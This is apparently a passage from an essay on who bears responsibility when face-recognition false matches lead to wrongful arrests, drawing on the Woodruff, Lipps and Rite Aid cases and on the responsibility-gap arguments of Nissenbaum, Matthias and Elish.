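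A settlement creates no precedent for other cities, and another suit in Detroit failed. In February 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A face-recognition search using gas station video had led them to her photograph, and the victim had then picked her from a line-up. She spent ten hours in jail before the police admitted their mistake. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that Judge Judith Levy found the arrest troubling but dismissed the suit in August 2025 because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The lawyer planned to appeal.

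The line-up seems to be the main difference between Woodruff's case and Osorio's. If so, the law gives detectives an incentive to show a witness the software's candidate, because doing so better protects them from a lawsuit, even though a witness who picks a look-alike adds very little evidence. Detroit's rules remove that incentive, but they apply only in Detroit. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

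### Rite Aid

Shops can accuse people without asking a judge for a warrant. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The FTC alleged that between 2012 and 2020 the company had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. It also alleged that employees acting on false alerts had followed customers, searched them and accused them in front of other people, and that in one case they had stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

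According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it, filled the gallery with poor images and trained its staff inadequately. In its contract, one vendor expressly made no promise that the face recognition was accurate. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person at over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle. A manager could have worked out from the stores' locations that most of those alerts were wrong.

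Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement, so they never went to trial. The order banned the company from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable precautions. The agency did not need to explain why the network had confused any two customers, or to blame the employees who responded to the alerts.

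### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that when many people contribute to a computer system that causes harm, there may be no single person who both caused the harm and was at fault. She called this the problem of many hands. She also warned about people who blame the computer and about companies that claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. The vendor's contract with Rite Aid is an example of the latter.

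In the case of Angela Lipps, one police department ran the face-recognition search, another sought the warrant and federal marshals arrested her. In its answer to the lawsuit, the city of Fargo emphasises that other agencies conducted the searches, and contends that any fault belongs to Lipps or to parties outside its control. It also acknowledges that its police had no formal written policy on face recognition and no in-house training in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. Biometric Update thinks the city has a real chance of winning.

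But although many people were involved in these cases, their actions left a trail. Somebody sent the picture to West Fargo's software, somebody passed on the name, and Heck asked for the warrant. A detective who swears that there is reason to arrest someone takes responsibility for checking, however many people handled the name before. People who could have written a policy for Fargo also chose not to. The trail is weakest in the case of Kimberlee Williams, where the search came from somebody on an email list. A rule that police may use only searches with a named operator, product and version would fix that.

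### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias went further in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that it is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot fully do either, so some of the harm it causes will be nobody's responsibility in the traditional sense. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

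He is right about individual false matches. Nobody at the company that trained the network could have predicted that it would link Osorio to the man at the bank, and reading the parameters would not have helped. But anyone who runs such a system can predict that it will sometimes match the wrong person, and can measure roughly how often. The police also decide whether to phone an employer before making an arrest.

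In the cases above, opacity by scale didn't stop anyone from being held responsible. Secrecy did more damage. If Osorio's allegations are true, the court that issued the warrant didn't know that "investigative tools" meant face recognition, and Meredith saw good reason to think the court would have refused the warrant if it had been given a full account. Most of the remaining damage came from poor procedure, such as police failing to ask about alibis and building line-ups around the software's candidate. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, likewise blames police who treat candidates as probable cause instead of investigating them.

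Scale could still protect the developer. Suppose a woman sues the developer for training its network on too few photographs of people like her. She would have to show that this caused her false match, and nobody can trace one match to photographs missing from a training set. Retraining the network with more of them would change everyone's embeddings, so even if she no longer matched, the added photographs might not be the reason.

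Error rates can partly solve this problem. If better training would have cut the false match rate for her group from ten in a million to one in a million, about nine in ten of the group's false matches would not have happened. US courts sometimes accept similar reasoning about illnesses from toxic chemicals, where nobody can prove what caused one patient's cancer. A court could find that the poor training more likely than not caused her match, without knowing anything about the parameters. She would still need evidence of what better training could have achieved, which probably means getting the developer's own test results.

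### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. She was concerned that the operator would take the blame for a failure, even when they had little control over what happened, and that this would protect the technology and the company behind it.

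Kilmer is the nearest human in Osorio's case, but he doesn't fit this description if the allegations are true. He had weeks to investigate, a policy that required him to, and full control over what he wrote in the complaint. Heck's position is less clear, since his employer admits that it gave him neither a written policy nor in-house training. Rite Aid's shop staff come closest, because they had to respond to alerts from a system they hadn't chosen, with images they often couldn't judge. The FTC was sensible to pursue the company.

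American civil rights law makes it easier to sue a police officer than the city that employs them. A city is liable for an officer's constitutional violation only if the plaintiff shows that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train caused it, so Lipps's lawyers challenge Fargo's training and supervision as well as Heck's conduct. If a court holds only the detective liable, the force can keep the same software, threshold and habits.

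Officers will be at greater risk of unfair blame if police forces rely more on human review. A force could give an officer a list of look-alikes and a few seconds for each, then discipline the officer for confirming the wrong one. The passport staff, doing their ordinary job, chose correctly from only 48% of such lists. An employer who knows that figure and still treats the reviewer as the main safeguard is responsible for many of the wrong matches that reviewers confirm.

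### When everyone follows the rules

Some wrongful arrests would happen even with better procedure. Suppose the developer trained the network well, an independent laboratory tested it, and the police used a sensible threshold and a clear photograph, but the software still returns an innocent man as a match. He lives near the scene, has no alibi because he was asleep, and owns a car like the culprit's. A detective discloses all of this to a judge, who reasonably signs a warrant. The man spends a week in jail before a fingerprint clears him.

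Nobody in this story deserves blame, so Matthias's gap does appear here. The gap isn't unique to neural networks, since an honest witness can also pick the wrong man. Somebody can still owe the wrongly matched man compensation, because a duty to pay doesn't have to depend on fault. Nissenbaum proposed strict liability for some kinds of software, under which producers pay for the harm whether or not they were careless. For police searches, the simplest version would make the police force pay first and let it recover some of the money from the vendor by contract.

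Suppose police in a large state run 100,000 searches a year, and one in 50,000 leads to a wrongful arrest even though everyone followed the rules (both numbers are invented). Compensating those two people at $300,000 each, the amount Detroit paid Robert Williams, would cost $600,000 a year, or $6 a search. A force that finds its searches useful could afford that, and the vendor would have a financial reason to reduce false matches. But compensation is a poor substitute for checking an alibi, because money can't give someone back six months with their children.

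After the first mistake, the force also knows that the same network is likely to confuse the same two faces again, so the innocent person could come up in the next search for the same culprit. The force can record the error and show a warning to anyone whose search returns that person again. If it doesn't, and police arrest the same person again, the force can no longer claim that nobody was at fault.
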